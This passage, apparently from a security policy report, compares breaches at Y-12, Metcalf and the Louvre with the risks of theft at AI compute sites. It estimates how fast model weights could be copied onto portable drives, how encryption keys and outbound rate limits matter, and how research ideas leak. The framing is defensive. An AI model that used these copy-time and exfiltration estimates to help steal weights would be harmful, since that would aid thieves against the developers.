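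The $50 doesn't account for the danger to whoever asks. At Andrews, the crew could have asked the man what he was doing there, or phoned security if he worried them. At Manda Bay, going to look meant driving to within 20 meters of armed men. Guards who may meet attackers need to be able to approach from cover, with a radio and someone watching who can call for help if the innocent explanation is wrong.

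## Slow response and the race against the intruder

A guard who is ready to challenge an intruder still has to reach him before he achieves his aim. Someone has to notice the alarm, assess it and dispatch guards, who then have to travel to the spot, take control of the intruder and call for reinforcements if they need them. At Y-12 the drive was probably one of the shortest of these steps, though it is what people usually picture when they call a response slow.

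### A time budget

Suppose an intruder needs eight minutes to get from the first fence to the target, and enough guards can get there five minutes after someone judges the alarm genuine. If the operator assesses the alarm at the first fence, the guards have three minutes to spare. If he does so only when the intruder has three minutes left, they come two minutes late. In general, the margin is

$$M = D - t_A - R$$

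where $D$ is the delay the intruder faces after the first alarm, $t_A$ is the time until someone has assessed that alarm, and $R$ is the response time from then on. With eight minutes of delay, the margins are:

| Time until assessment | Guards need 5 minutes | Guards need 3 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 minutes | 3 minutes to spare | 5 minutes to spare |
| 2 minutes | 1 minute to spare | 3 minutes to spare |
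| 5 minutes | 2 minutes late | Just in time |
| 8 minutes | 5 minutes late | 3 minutes late |

In the formula, a minute of assessment counts the same as a minute of driving, so quicker guards can make up for a slightly slow operator. But if assessment takes five minutes, the guards have to cut their own time by 40% to reach the target at the same time as the intruder, and if it takes eight, the intruder is there before they set out.

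Average response times can hide how little faster guards would help. Suppose guards must arrive within eight minutes of an alarm to stop an intruder, and they take five minutes once the operator has assessed it. The operator assesses nine real alarms in ten in one minute, but takes ten minutes over the tenth because he dismisses it at first. His average is 1.9 minutes, which seems to leave the guards 1.1 minutes to spare, but they arrive seven minutes late for the tenth alarm. If the site spends heavily to cut the guards' time to three minutes, no outcome changes, because they are still five minutes late for that alarm and were already in time for the other nine.

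Shortening the guards' drive also costs more than speeding up assessment. It usually requires another guard post closer to the target, which adds four or five people to the payroll, while a quicker assessment may need only a working camera and an operator who checks it.

### How long the guards took at Y-12

Officials have kept the exact timeline of the Y-12 break-in classified. At the September 2012 hearing of the House Committee on Energy and Commerce, Friedman declined to say in public how long the guards' response was delayed, and Poneman said the time the activists took to cut the fences was classified too.

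The publicly available timings come mainly from one of the intruders, Megan Rice, the 82-year-old nun. The Center for Public Integrity's *How an 82-year-old exposed security lapses at nuclear facilities* reports her saying that the activists took a few hours to approach the site in the dark, then about 15 minutes to cut through four fences and reach the uranium building. They then waited another 15 minutes or so for the first guard. Gusterson (2015) writes that they waited half an hour to be arrested, which may be consistent with the first account because the arrest came some time after the first guard arrived.

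Rice's fourth fence is the site's outer boundary, which runs along a ridge and has no sensors. The alarms started only at the first of the three fences around the building. According to a federal agent's affidavit, the activists set off "numerous alarms and sensors" as they moved between those three (Oak Ridge Today, *Special agent says Y-12 intruders entered from north, cut fences, activated alarms*, 2012).

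Poneman told Congress that if the system had worked, guards would have been there within one or two minutes. If ten of Rice's first 15 minutes came after the first alarm, the first guard arrived about 25 minutes after that alarm. If the guard's drive took two minutes, 23 minutes passed before he set out, and doubling the speed of the patrol cars would have saved only one minute. These figures are rough, since Rice was estimating from memory and Poneman was describing how the system should have worked, but they would have to be very wrong for driving time to be the main problem.

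The activists spent some of the lost time within a few yards of armed officers, stringing red tape around pillars beneath one of the building's watchtowers. According to sources quoted in POGO's *Guard Scapegoated in the Y-12 Security Debacle*, the guard in the nearest tower didn't know anyone was inside the fence until he heard the hammering, and his camera was not working.

Representative Joe Barton thought alarms should start before anyone gets close enough to a fence to cut it. Poneman replied that the first sensor has to go somewhere, and that covering the ridge would mean watching "acres and acres". Sensors farther out would give guards more time, but they would also pick up more animals and produce more nuisance alarms. They would probably have helped little at Y-12, because the guards did not use most of the warning they already had.

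### One officer and a mobile phone

The first officer to arrive, Kirk Garland, came alone. According to the DOE Office of Inspector General, he and the second officer got their orders by mobile phone, although the site's security plans generally prohibited this. Under the rules, an encrypted radio system was the guards' main means of communication, but this was not clear in NNSA's policy.

The guards used phones, which reach one person at a time, instead of the radio, which reaches every guard on the channel. Eight guard vehicles eventually lined up behind Garland's. If a supervisor had to phone the eight drivers in turn, at 30 seconds each, the last would hear the news after four minutes, half of the imaginary intruder's eight minutes. The site's radio system also recorded what people said, so the use of phones left investigators without a complete record of the night and made it harder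 to work out who knew what, and when.

Garland stayed in his vehicle briefly to answer a call from a supervisor. The inspectors found that after the activists approached him, he left his weapon where they might have been able to reach it. When the supervisor arrived and told him to provide cover while the supervisor put on protective gear, Garland did not, and kept looking away at other parts of the site.

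Garland disputes this account. He told a newspaper he kept his gun holstered because he could tell the activists were not a threat, according to Exchange Monitor's *Nuclear Security & Deterrence Monitor Vol. 22 No. 09*. His dismissal notice accused him of "blatant disregard for the situation" and, he said, of turning his back on the activists while they lit a candle. He told POGO he didn't recall turning his back, and Rice said he never took his eyes off them. Huotari (2012), in *Guard, union president defend security officer performance during Y-12 breach*, quotes him as saying he did his job "exactly the way I've been trained for 30 years".

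Rice was there and had little to gain from defending Garland, though she may have felt sorry for him because he lost his job over her protest. The inspectors talked to more people but did not see it happen. Even if they are right, it was partly sensible for Garland to look around the site, because three visible intruders may have companions. Rice said the security chief first asked whether there were any others. One officer cannot watch three people, search for a fourth and talk on the phone at the same time, so some of Garland's apparent incompetence was a result of sending him alone.

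Garland told a supervisor that peace activists were there and asked for backup. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists argued that real terrorists would likely have killed him at once. He could not then have reported the intrusion or asked for help. A site that waits for the first officer's report before sending anyone else may therefore respond most slowly to the most dangerous intruders.

The second officer came several minutes later and was the first to draw a gun. Oak Ridge Today's *Y-12 protester case expected to go to jury this afternoon* (2013) identifies him as Sergeant Chad Riggs. He appears to be the supervisor in the inspectors' account. A lieutenant locked down the whole protected area only after the supervisor arrived. Tactical teams and armored patrols then went out, vehicle barriers went up and guards searched for other intruders.

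Y-12 mounted the strong response it was supposed to, but perhaps half an hour after the first alarm. A lockdown that late would still have made it harder for thieves to escape, but it would not have stopped a saboteur at the wall or a second group that had used the half hour to go elsewhere, as the three Taliban teams did at Camp Bastion.

By POGO's account, Garland was the only person who lost his job outright. Representative Mike Rogers told the House Committee on Armed Services in February 2013 that "a few guards" had been fired, but no federal officials. Either way, the punishment fell mostly on the last people to respond. Any mistakes Garland made took up only the last few minutes, after others had already lost more than 20.

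Exercises had not exposed this problem. Representative Michael Burgess, who had watched an impressive mock battle at Los Alamos, asked why Y-12 used none of that force. A mock battle tests what guards do once they know they are under attack, and the Y-12 guards did not know. Some of Y-12's mock battles were not a fair test of the fighting either. The 2004 investigation into leaked test scenarios also found that the guard force had brought in extra people before mock attacks, placed them around the buildings it knew were the targets, and disabled the gear that registered when a guard had been "shot".

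### Metcalf

The gunmen who fired on Pacific Gas and Electric's Metcalf substation near San Jose on 16 April 2013 never had to cross its fence. The police files are not public. Rebecca Smith of the Wall Street Journal put together a timeline in *Assault on California Power Station Raises Alarm on Potential for Terrorism* (2014):

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:58 a.m. | Someone cuts telephone cables nearby |
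| 1:31 a.m. | A camera records the start of the shooting |
| 1:37 a.m. | Motion sensors at the fence send the company an alarm |
| 1:41 a.m. | The sheriff's office receives a call about gunfire |
| 1:45 a.m. | Transformers start to fail |
| 1:50 a.m. | The attack ends |
| 1:51 a.m. | Police arrive |
| 3:15 a.m. | A company worker arrives to inspect the damage |

The police arrived ten minutes after the call, about a minute after the gunmen had left. The substation was dark and quiet, and its fence was locked. The police couldn't get in, saw nothing suspicious and left, although 17 transformers inside were damaged and leaking oil.

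If the company had called the police as soon as its sensors went off, and the police had taken the same ten minutes, they would have arrived at 1:47, with three minutes of shooting left and most of the damage done. The time budget suits this attack badly because the attackers destroyed more equipment each minute, whereas a theft either succeeds or fails. Only a much earlier warning, or a wall that stopped bullets, would have made a large difference.

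The officers' departure is a separate failure and looks easier to prevent. By 1:51 the company's control center had alarms from the fence and from failing equipment. Nobody seems to have combined those alarms with what the officers could see, or given the officers a way in. They arrived quickly but achieved almost nothing because they could not assess what they found.

In August 2014, burglars cut through the fence of the same substation and took construction equipment, although the company had strengthened security there after the shooting. According to an internal memo later reported by NBC Bay Area, the company was still years away from robust physical security. The burglary did far less damage than the shooting, but it is in one way more worrying because ordinary thieves, unlike the gunmen, had to cross the perimeter, and they succeeded even though the company had good reason to expect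 another attack.

### Pelindaba

In November 2007, armed men got through the electric fence at Pelindaba, a South African nuclear site that held weapons-grade uranium, reached its emergency control center and shot an employee there. By most accounts they spent about 45 minutes inside and escaped, while guards exchanged fire with a second group elsewhere on the perimeter. South African officials treated the raid as a burglary, but outside experts suspected something worse. It is disputed whether the men wanted the uranium and whether the two groups were working together.

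### Four minutes at the Louvre

On the morning of 19 October 2025, thieves parked a truck with a furniture lift beside the Louvre, and two of them rode it up to a balcony of the Apollo Gallery. They cut their way in, broke open two display cases and left with eight pieces of the French crown jewels, worth an estimated €88 million. They spent less than four minutes in the gallery and escaped about eight minutes after the truck arrived.

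The French culture ministry's inspectorate found that the thieves who robbed the Louvre in October 2025 escaped with only about 30 seconds to spare. Its head, Noël Corbin, told a Senate committee that December that only one of the two outside cameras covering the break-in point had been working, and that the control room didn't have enough screens to watch every feed live. By the time someone looked at the right feed, it was too late. The police also went to the wrong place at first.

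The museum's director, Laurence des Cars, had told senators in October that the only camera on that part of the outside wall pointed west, away from the balcony. Her account differs from the inspectorate's on the number of cameras, but in both, nobody was watching the lift go up. The head of the Paris police said the first alert to reach his officers came from a passing cyclist.

The first minutes, while the thieves were still outside, mattered most. Suppose enough police could arrive five minutes after an assessed alarm. If an operator had recognized the lift as a threat when the truck parked, the police would have arrived with about three minutes to spare. If the first alarm came from the gallery window, about four minutes later, the police would have been a minute late even if the operator reacted immediately. But trucks with lifts are common in Paris, so even an operator with a perfect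 view might have mistaken the thieves for workers, just as the officers at Y-12 attributed the hammering to workers.

Experts from the jeweler Van Cleef & Arpels warned the museum in a 2019 audit that the balcony was a weak point that someone could reach with lifting equipment. The current management learned of the audit only after the theft. The audit is much stronger evidence of neglect than the general warning about military bases before the Brize Norton break-in, because it specified the place and the method.

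In November 2025, France's Court of Auditors criticized the museum more broadly for putting acquisitions and other visible projects ahead of maintenance and security. Only 39% of its rooms had cameras in 2024, and it did not expect to finish its security upgrade until 2032. The widely cited 39% figure has little bearing on this theft, because the museum lost its chance to respond in time while the thieves were still outside. One more working camera there, with someone watching it, might have helped more than cameras in every room.

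Had the police come 30 seconds sooner, they would have met the thieves at the foot of the lift, with no guarantee of catching them. Still, the gap was so short that many small improvements could have closed it. A display case that held out for another minute would have gained as much time as a police car that came a minute sooner.

The type of loot also shortened the thieves' exit. Jewels fit in a bag, so the thieves were ready to leave as soon as they had them. Moving and loading a large bronze would have taken several minutes, giving responders more time to contain them. When the loot is small, thieves need only the time it takes to run or ride away, so a site that relies on catching them on the way out has very little time to do it.

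### Gradual or automatic

Guards usually escalate gradually. One person checks the alarm, then one officer goes to the scene, and a supervisor decides what happens next. The case for this is strong at a site with many nuisance alarms. If a site with 100 nuisance alarms a day closed its gates for ten minutes each time, it could be closed for more than 16 hours a day.

Gradual escalation also saves lives. Friedman told Congress that sharpshooters at Y-12 had testified that they might have shot the activists if they had had a clear view of them. If guards had been required to open fire on anyone inside the fence, they would probably have killed three unarmed people, one of whom had a heart condition.

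Gradual escalation is weak because each step waits until someone is convinced the threat is real. At Y-12, the two officers who mishandled the alarms were never convinced, and the lockdown waited for a supervisor. If five people must each make the right decision in turn, and each independently does so 90% of the time, the whole sequence works only 59% of the time.

Some steps take so little effort and are so easy to undo that nobody needs to decide on them. Whenever three neighboring sensors go off in a row, a site could send two cars and announce it over the radio. Even if deer and squalls make such runs 100 times as common as coincidence alone would, the imaginary site has only about one every two days. If each trip takes two officers 15 minutes, the rule uses half an hour of officers' time every two days. Closing the gates for ten minutes on each run would add up to about 30 hours a year.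 Managers of a busy plant might reasonably refuse that, so the lockdown could wait until someone sees a person or a cut fence.

The same approach works for reinforcements. If the first officers don't report by radio within a minute of arriving, more guards can set out without waiting to learn whether the officers are on the phone or have been shot.

Automatic responses have drawbacks. Guards who often answer an alarm and find only a deer will start to drive more slowly, which is another reason for unannounced tests. Sending the same cars to every series of alarms could also draw guards away from the target just as a second group of intruders arrives, so the rule should keep enough guards there, as gendarmes stay at their posts in French nuclear plants. Such a rule would not have helped at the Louvre, where there was no series of alarms until the thieves were at the window.

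At Y-12, a rule covering only the lockdown would have saved the few minutes between Garland's arrival and the supervisor's. A rule that sent cars after the third alarm would have saved about 20 minutes, based on the rough timings above.

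## How stealing data differs from stealing material

Although the guards at Y-12 responded late, the site could still check its stock to find out whether any uranium was missing. An AI compute site cannot do this after a break-in, because a thief who copies a file leaves the original in place. This makes the theft harder to notice and nearly impossible to undo, although files are in some ways easier to defend than physical material.

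### What there is to steal

The model weights are the most obvious target, but a site may also hold the code that trains the model, unpublished research results, and the cryptographic keys that unlock the rest.

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organization RAND, focuses on the weights because they combine everything that is expensive about a model. It cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running a model of that generation cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words). At that price, a thief could generate more than 11 trillion words for what GPT-4 cost to train. These figures are for older models, but the gap between training and running costs is so wide that newer figures are unlikely to close it.

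The same report introduced the five security levels that people in the field now use, SL1 to SL5. Each level is the protection a company needs against attackers of a given capability. The highest, SL5, now has a draft standard and is meant to withstand the best-resourced operations that states can mount.

### How large the weights are

The size of a weights file is easy to estimate:

$$\text{file size} = \text{number of parameters} \times \text{bytes per parameter}$$

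A model's parameters are its weights. Mistral Large 4, for example, a model from the French company Mistral, has about 1.05 trillion parameters, according to menow.fr's *Mistral ouvre les poids de Large 4*. News.at's *Mistral Large 4* reported that Mistral put the weights online on 29 October 2026, so nobody needs to steal them.

Only about 52 billion of the model's parameters are active at each step. The model consists largely of 128 specialized parts, and each step uses four of them, plus a separate part that always runs. This saves computing but doesn't shrink the file, because different steps need different parts.

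The number of bytes per parameter depends on how precisely the company stores each number. Two bytes are common, and one byte or half a byte gives a smaller, somewhat cruder copy. The last two columns show how long it takes to copy each version at a slow and a fast rate:

| Bytes per parameter | File size | At 200 megabytes a second | At 5 gigabytes a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.1 terabytes | 2 hours 55 minutes | 7 minutes |
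| 1 | 1.05 terabytes | 88 minutes | 3.5 minutes |
| 0.5 | 0.53 terabytes | 44 minutes | 1 minute 45 seconds |

A round terabyte takes about 83 minutes at the slow rate and 200 seconds at the fast one.

Storing files of this size no longer requires large equipment. Sandisk lists a 2-terabyte memory card that weighs 0.26 grams and measures about 15 by 11 by 1 millimeters. It can hold either of the smaller versions in the table, but not quite the largest. Sandisk also makes a card for professional cameras that holds up to 4 terabytes. KIOXIA offers server drives of up to 245.76 terabytes, enough for 117 copies of the largest version.

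The fast rate in the table is optimistic for a thief with any of these devices. A copy can go no faster than the slower of the two devices, and writing is usually slower than reading. The Kioxia drive can read up to 12 gigabytes a second, according to StorageReview, but a similar 245-terabyte drive from Micron writes at no more than 3, according to HotHardware. Sandisk lists top writing speeds of 3.5 gigabytes a second for its camera card and only 150 megabytes a second for the small one. At 3 gigabytes a second, copying a terabyte takes about five and a half minutes.

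Copying time counts as delay, just as a wall does, if somebody has noticed the intruder. Suppose guards arrive five minutes after an assessed alarm, and the alarm comes just as the copying starts. They would interrupt an 83-minute copy with 78 minutes left, but they would arrive 100 seconds after a 200-second copy finished. The Louvre thieves spent about as long in the gallery as the faster copy takes.

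An interrupted copy may also be much less useful than a complete one. A thief who gets away with only half a kilogram of uranium can still use it, whereas a model with half its numbers missing probably won't work. A thief with enough computing power might be able to repair a small gap, so a site shouldn't assume that a nearly complete copy is useless. Interrupting the theft of research documents doesn't make the ones already copied less useful, since each can be used by itself.

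### What a copy leaves behind

Nuclear sites count their material. Y-12 has to keep inventories in four categories based on the material's weight and how attractive it would be to a thief, according to the DOE Office of Inspector General's *Allegations Regarding Management of Highly Enriched Uranium* (2015). Suppose staff count the 1,000 containers in a vault once a month. If someone takes one, staff will find 999 at the next count, on average about 15 days after the theft. If someone copies one of 1,000 files, all 1,000 are still there, unchanged. The copying leaves a trace only if the system records that the file was read, and that record helps only if someone checks it.

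Stolen data is also harder to detect on the way out. Uranium emits radiation, so a site can put detectors at its gates. A memory card holding model weights emits nothing that distinguishes it from a card holding other files, and it weighs the same.

The greatest difference may be in what police can recover after an arrest. If five kilograms of uranium are missing and the police find five kilograms, the site has everything back. If they find a memory card with a model's weights on it, they have recovered one copy and can't tell how many others exist. Unlike someone who sells stolen uranium, someone who sells a file still has it and can sell it again. RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time had leaked irreversibly, citing reports about models from Meta and Mistral.

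Containment protects data much less well than it protects material. If guards catch every thief at the gate, nothing stolen from a vault gets away, but someone may already have sent a copy of a file out by another route. The guards can rule that out only by checking the computers' records.

#### The CIA's missing year

The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) learned of the largest data loss in its history on 7 March 2017, when WikiLeaks announced that it had obtained hacking tools from the agency, a leak known as Vault 7. The CIA's *WikiLeaks Task Force Final Report* (2017) concluded that an employee had stolen the data in the spring of 2016, about a year earlier.

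Even after the theft, the task force could not say how much data had been taken. Its estimate ranged from 180 gigabytes to 34 terabytes, a 189-fold difference. That much uncertainty in a uranium inventory would itself be a scandal. At 200 megabytes a second, copying the smaller amount would take 15 minutes and the larger 47 hours.

The uncertainty came from missing records. The tools were on a separate software development network that lacked user activity monitoring and a thorough server audit. Users shared administrator passwords and could access old data indefinitely, and removable media had no effective controls. The network had nevertheless passed its certification and complied with every agency requirement of the time. Y-12's new alarm system had similarly met its formal requirements while overwhelming operators with alarms.

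The task force concluded that if the employee had given the data to a foreign state and nobody had published it, the agency "might still be unaware of the loss", and that the same was true of most data on its other systems of this kind. This is a judgment about something that didn't happen, but it is hard to dispute, since the CIA had found no sign of the theft on its own in a year. Known data thefts are therefore even less representative than known break-ins, since a patrol can at least find a cut fence.

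The case is limited as evidence about perimeters because the thief was an employee who did not have to break in, and because the public version of the report does not describe how the data left the building. It became public only because of a court case. Senator Wyden's office wrote in *Wyden Questions Intelligence Community Cybersecurity Following Damning CIA Report* that he had obtained the redacted excerpts from the Department of Justice after they were used as evidence.

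### Discs and laptops at Y-12

A site can at least count the objects that hold its data. The Department of Energy formally required this after a series of incidents. In 2004 it halted all work with classified removable media across its sites, then designated media holding secret nuclear data or anything more sensitive as "accountable", according to *Internal Controls over Accountable Classified Removable Electronic Media*, an inspection report on Oak Ridge National Laboratory, Y-12's neighbor. Sites had to label and list every such disc, tape or drive.

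Three years before the break-in, inspectors checked how well Y-12 followed these rules. They inventoried 1,761 of the site's 9,396 accountable items, or about 19%. The problems reported in DOE Office of Inspector General's *Y-12 National Security Complex Accountable Classified Removable Electronic Media Program* (2009) concern objects that had never been added to the list of accountable items.

One was a failed hard drive from a secret network. The staff who removed it didn't believe it held secret data, so they didn't mark or register it. The others were in a safe. A custodian told the inspectors that he was keeping 50 or 60 hard drives there of unknown origin, contents and classification, which had been awaiting destruction for up to five or six years. The inspectors found that someone had taken the drives apart, leaving 332 loose discs and tapes. Y-12 had put off destroying them because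 other media had priority.

The discs were in a safe, and the custodian protected them as if they were classified, so there is no particular reason to think that anyone stole one. But nobody could have shown that none was missing, because without an earlier count, 332 discs could be the full set or a set of 333 with one gone. Y-12 then destroyed them all, which was the right thing to do but ended any chance of learning what they had held.

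A count can miss a theft even when the list of items is good. If five of the 9,396 listed items had been missing and the inspectors had picked their 1,761 at random, they would have had a 35% chance of missing all five. A complete count would find all five losses, but it would not reveal that somebody had copied a disc and put it back.

The Justice Department's inspector general later found similar faults at the Federal Bureau of Investigation. SecurityWeek's *FBI Fails to Secure Sensitive Storage Media Destined for Destruction, Audit Reveals* describes drives, some holding classified information, that sat for long periods on poorly guarded pallets at the facility where they were due to be destroyed. In both cases the media were being retired, so the people responsible for them no longer needed them, and nobody else had taken an interest.

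Large data centers regularly replace drives. Suppose a site has 20,000 drives and replaces 1% of them, or 200, each year. If the staff lose track of one in 100 of those, two drives go missing every year without any intruder.

Y-12 also had trouble keeping unauthorized devices out. On 24 October 2006, its cyber security staff found an unauthorized laptop with a wireless connection in a restricted area, according to the DOE Office of Inspector General's *Incident of Security Concern at the Y-12 National Security Complex* (2008). A sign at the entrance prohibited such equipment without prior approval. The laptop belonged to Oak Ridge National Laboratory, and the staff who found it let its user leave the site with it. Staff took up to an hour to recover the laptop, and by then it was less useful as evidence.

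Further checks showed that up to 37 other laptops might have entered the same area improperly in recent years. Nine of the 38 had been abroad, and two of those had wireless capability and had been in countries the department considered sensitive. Most contained malware. A forensic laboratory found no classified information on any of them, and the department's security offices found no sign that anyone had broken into its systems.

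The incident was handled in ways familiar from the other Y-12 inquiries. A written report was due at headquarters within 32 hours but arrived after six days, partly because Y-12 and the laboratory were unsure which of them should send it. Four months later, an important local counterintelligence officer didn't know there were more files on the case.

The 38 missed laptops show lax enforcement more than an inability to find devices. They belonged to people who worked at the site, and at least one computer security officer claimed not to know the rules. The case therefore doesn't quite show that the site could never stop a memory card. But a search that depends on people knowing and following the rules will fail for small devices at least as often as for large ones, and a memory card is much easier to hide in a jacket than a laptop.

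### Encrypted storage and its keys

Encryption would have made the unlabeled discs much less worrying. An encrypted drive scrambles everything it stores, and only someone with the right key can unscramble it. Kioxia offers its large server drives in self-encrypting versions, according to BigDATAwire. A thief who pulled one from a server without the key would have terabytes of what look like random numbers. Encryption keys are often 256 bits long, and someone testing a trillion trillion of them every second would need more than $10^{45}$ years, on average, to find the right one.

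A stolen kilogram of uranium is as useful to whoever has it as it was to the owner, while a stolen drive can be worth no more than the hardware if the thief can't read the data. Taking a drive instead of copying it also leaves an empty slot, so the theft is about as easy to notice as the theft of a container.

A site that encrypts its model weights still has to protect the keys. A 256-bit key takes up 32 bytes and fits on a sticky note, while the 1.05-terabyte version of Mistral Large 4 is about 33 billion times larger. Any protection the weights get from their size therefore doesn't extend to the keys.

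A key can also leak long after the theft, and a thief who kept the encrypted file could then read it. The site can change its keys when it discovers a loss, but this protects only the data it still holds.

Storing encrypted files and their keys separately helps only if different people and systems control them. Suppose a thief has a 10% chance of getting the encrypted file and a 10% chance of getting the key. The chance of getting both is 1% if the two are independent, but 10% if one administrator password opens both. At the CIA, where users shared such passwords, storing the keys separately might have added very little protection.

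Another limit of drive encryption is that the weights have to be decrypted somewhere in the system, because the chips that run a model can't use them in encrypted form. Drive encryption therefore protects against someone who carries the drive away, but does much less against someone with an authorized user's access.

This is one reason why an intruder can reach a server without obtaining the model. RAND lists 38 ways attackers might go after weights, in nine categories. One category, unauthorized physical access, has seven entries, ranging from reaching a sensitive machine or planting a portable device to an armed break-in or a military takeover. RAND counted an attack as successful if it directly helped the attacker toward the weights, even if it didn't provide them by itself. An intruder standing in front of a rack may therefore count as successful without having a file he can read. The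 Y-12 intruders were at a comparable point when they reached the outer wall of the uranium building.

The scores for physical attacks deserve some caution because the 32 experts RAND interviewed gave widely varying answers about physical access. They largely agreed about ordinary hacking, and they agreed more about weak attackers than about strong ones.

Staff at a uranium plant have to handle the uranium, but most people who use a model never need to read the whole weights file. They send the model questions and get answers, so a company can give them an interface that doesn't let them copy the weights. RAND gave this further advantage for defenders as a reason for concentrating on weights.

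### Does size protect the weights?

In *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), Erich Grunewald and Asher Brass Gershovich call model weights "uniquely defensible" because nobody can memorize terabytes or pass them on in conversation, and because files that large are harder to move out covertly. RAND made a similar point in 2024, when it expected models to keep growing.

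The part about memory is beyond dispute, and the part about covert removal is right for networks. Suppose a site limits the traffic leaving the servers that hold the weights to 1 megabyte a second. Copying 1.05 terabytes then takes 12 days, while a 100-megabyte file takes under two minutes. If the people watching the network have a 10% chance of noticing the larger transfer on any given day, they have a 72% chance of noticing it over the 12 days. This calculation assumes that somebody is watching and that each day is a fresh chance, which was not the case at the CIA, where the theft went unnoticed for a year.

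The argument is much weaker for portable drives. A network limit doesn't stop someone from carrying a copy out in a pocket, and a memory card holding a terabyte is no heavier or bulkier than one holding a single photograph. The file's size then protects it only by making it slower to copy, which takes minutes to hours. IAPS's optimism is reasonable for the routes listed in its summary, which are main networks, management networks and covert channels.

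The CIA's task force provides the best real evidence on whether size makes data harder to steal, and that evidence is mixed. The task force judged with moderate confidence that WikiLeaks did not have the "Gold" folder, which held the final versions of the agency's tools. It gave three reasons: the folder's size, several terabytes, made it harder to export; the folder was better protected; and WikiLeaks had published older versions of the tools although those in Gold were easier to use. Size may have helped keep Gold from WikiLeaks, but nobody can separate its effect from that of the better protection. The task force also couldn't rule out that the employee had taken 34 terabytes, several times the size of Gold.

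Storage capacity has grown since 2016, and one of Kioxia's largest drives could now hold 34 terabytes seven times over. Models will probably grow too, but a model ten times as large as Mistral Large 4, at one byte per parameter, would fill only about 4% of such a drive. It would no longer fit on a single memory card of the kind Sandisk sells today, so a thief might have to carry something that a search is more likely to find.

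### Ideas that fit in a memory

Size does not protect research ideas. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends RAND's work on weights to "algorithmic insights", the techniques and design knowledge that make AI systems better or cheaper. An insight may exist in code, documents and the heads of the people who worked on it, and it can leak through a conversation or a screen that someone else can see. An IAPS report draws the same contrast between weights and ideas, but the two reports share an author, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two independent groups would be.

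These ideas can be very valuable. Between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. An idea worth a year of such progress would let a thief train an equally good model with about 35% of the computing. The ideas may also help the thief build the next model, whereas stolen weights provide only one finished model that will soon be out of date. However, the weights may reveal some of the methods that produced them.

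Gates and guards can do little to stop information from leaking through people. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted experts, who rated human sources as a highly feasible route for attackers at every level, including the least capable. Many leaks happen without an attacker, when researchers talk to friends or speak at conferences.

The main remedy is to let fewer people know the complete method. Suppose 200 people know it, and each has a 0.5% chance of leaking it in a given year. The chance that at least one leaks it that year is 63%. If only 20 people know it, the chance falls to about 10%, but the other 180 can't build on the method or notice its mistakes. For the two highest levels of protection, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also describe isolated workplaces, government-standard vetting, and restrictions on where researchers may travel and whom they may communicate with. They accept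 that a company might reasonably choose strong protection for its weights and much weaker protection for its ideas.

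## Which failure patterns apply to AI compute sites

No official body appears to have published an inquiry into a physical break-in at an AI compute site, though break-ins may have happened. American data centers have no general duty to report intrusions, so agencies and the public rarely hear of them, according to *Securing the Stack* (2026), a report by the think tank American Security Project. Companies can also keep computer breaches private. According to IAPS, OpenAI did not notify the authorities of a significant one in 2023 because it judged that the attacker was acting alone.

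The comparison therefore has to use related cases, such as a computer intrusion at a nuclear laboratory, thefts of data center equipment from trucks and protests at building sites. Where there are no related cases, it relies on analogy with Y-12 and the other breaches.

| Pattern | At an AI compute site | Nearest evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Ignored alarms | Applies to computer alerts as well as door alarms | A network intrusion at a nuclear laboratory |
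| Broken equipment | Applies to a longer list of equipment | The CIA's missing records |
| Divided responsibility | Applies, probably more strongly | Leases and contracts, but no known breach |
| Intruders taken for workers | Applies unchanged | Freight thefts by false carriers |
| Intruders assumed harmless | Applies, and is harder to check afterwards | Protests at Dutch data centers |
| Slow response | Matters less at the gate and more on the network | Copying speeds only |

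### Alerts that nobody may act on

Idaho National Laboratory runs experimental nuclear reactors for the Department of Energy. Its cybersecurity chief, Robert Roser, describes a breach there in FedTech's *How Idaho National Laboratory Turned a Cyberattack Into a Zero-Trust Roadmap* (2026). The attackers, whom investigators later linked to China, got in through an internet-facing application. The application's developer had used a component with a known weakness and left the default login details in place.

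According to FedTech, Roser said that the monitoring tools had flagged the problem but "weren't allowed to react". Users had complained that the tools slowed their work, and somebody had effectively disabled some of them. The Secret Service had similarly removed the sound from an alarm at the White House to avoid disruption.

This is the best evidence that the pattern carries over to computers, though it has limits. Roser doesn't date the breach, he was describing problems from shortly after he joined the laboratory, and the article promotes the security products the laboratory bought afterwards. The attackers also came over the internet, so no guard had a chance to stop them.

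Roser's team found the intruders within 24 hours and disconnected the affected systems after about 36. At an AI compute site, that would be quick enough only if data left slowly. Copying out a 1.05-terabyte model takes 12 days at 1 megabyte a second, so a team that reacts in 36 hours has more than ten days to spare. At 100 megabytes a second, the copy takes under three hours, and the same team is 33 hours late. Limiting the rate of outbound data therefore gives defenders more time to respond, as a thicker wall does against physical intruders.

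AI companies have a stronger reason than Idaho's users to stop their tools from reacting. Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) points out that monitoring methods from office networks may not cope with the volume of data inside a training cluster, and that the cost of lost computing time complicates any decision to halt it. If a cluster costs $2 million a day, halting it for ten minutes costs about $14,000. Doing so for 20 false alerts a day would cost almost $280,000, or 14% of the cluster's daily cost, and managers would probably turn off the automatic halts.

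A less disruptive automatic response is to cut the outbound connection and leave the training run alone. Training can usually continue without the connection, so a false alert does almost no harm. At a site that serves customers, cutting the connection would interrupt the service, so people would still have to decide whether to do it.

Door alarms and computer alerts may also go to different teams. If a data hall produces ten harmless door alarms and ten harmless computer alerts a day, a computer alert will follow a door alarm within five minutes by chance about once every three days. Somebody who sees both streams can investigate each such pair thoroughly, but two teams that each see only one stream will never know that a pair occurred.

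The pairs of alerts will be more frequent in practice, because a technician who opens a rack and restarts a server causes both. The two teams could explain most of these pairs by checking a shared list of approved jobs. This assumes that AI companies divide the work between two teams, as Y-12 did with its cameras and guards within a single site.

### Longer lists of things that must work

Fence sensors and cameras at an AI compute site fail in the same ways as they do anywhere else. Operators who want to keep data from leaving the site also have to keep exit screening, removable-media records and access logs in working order.

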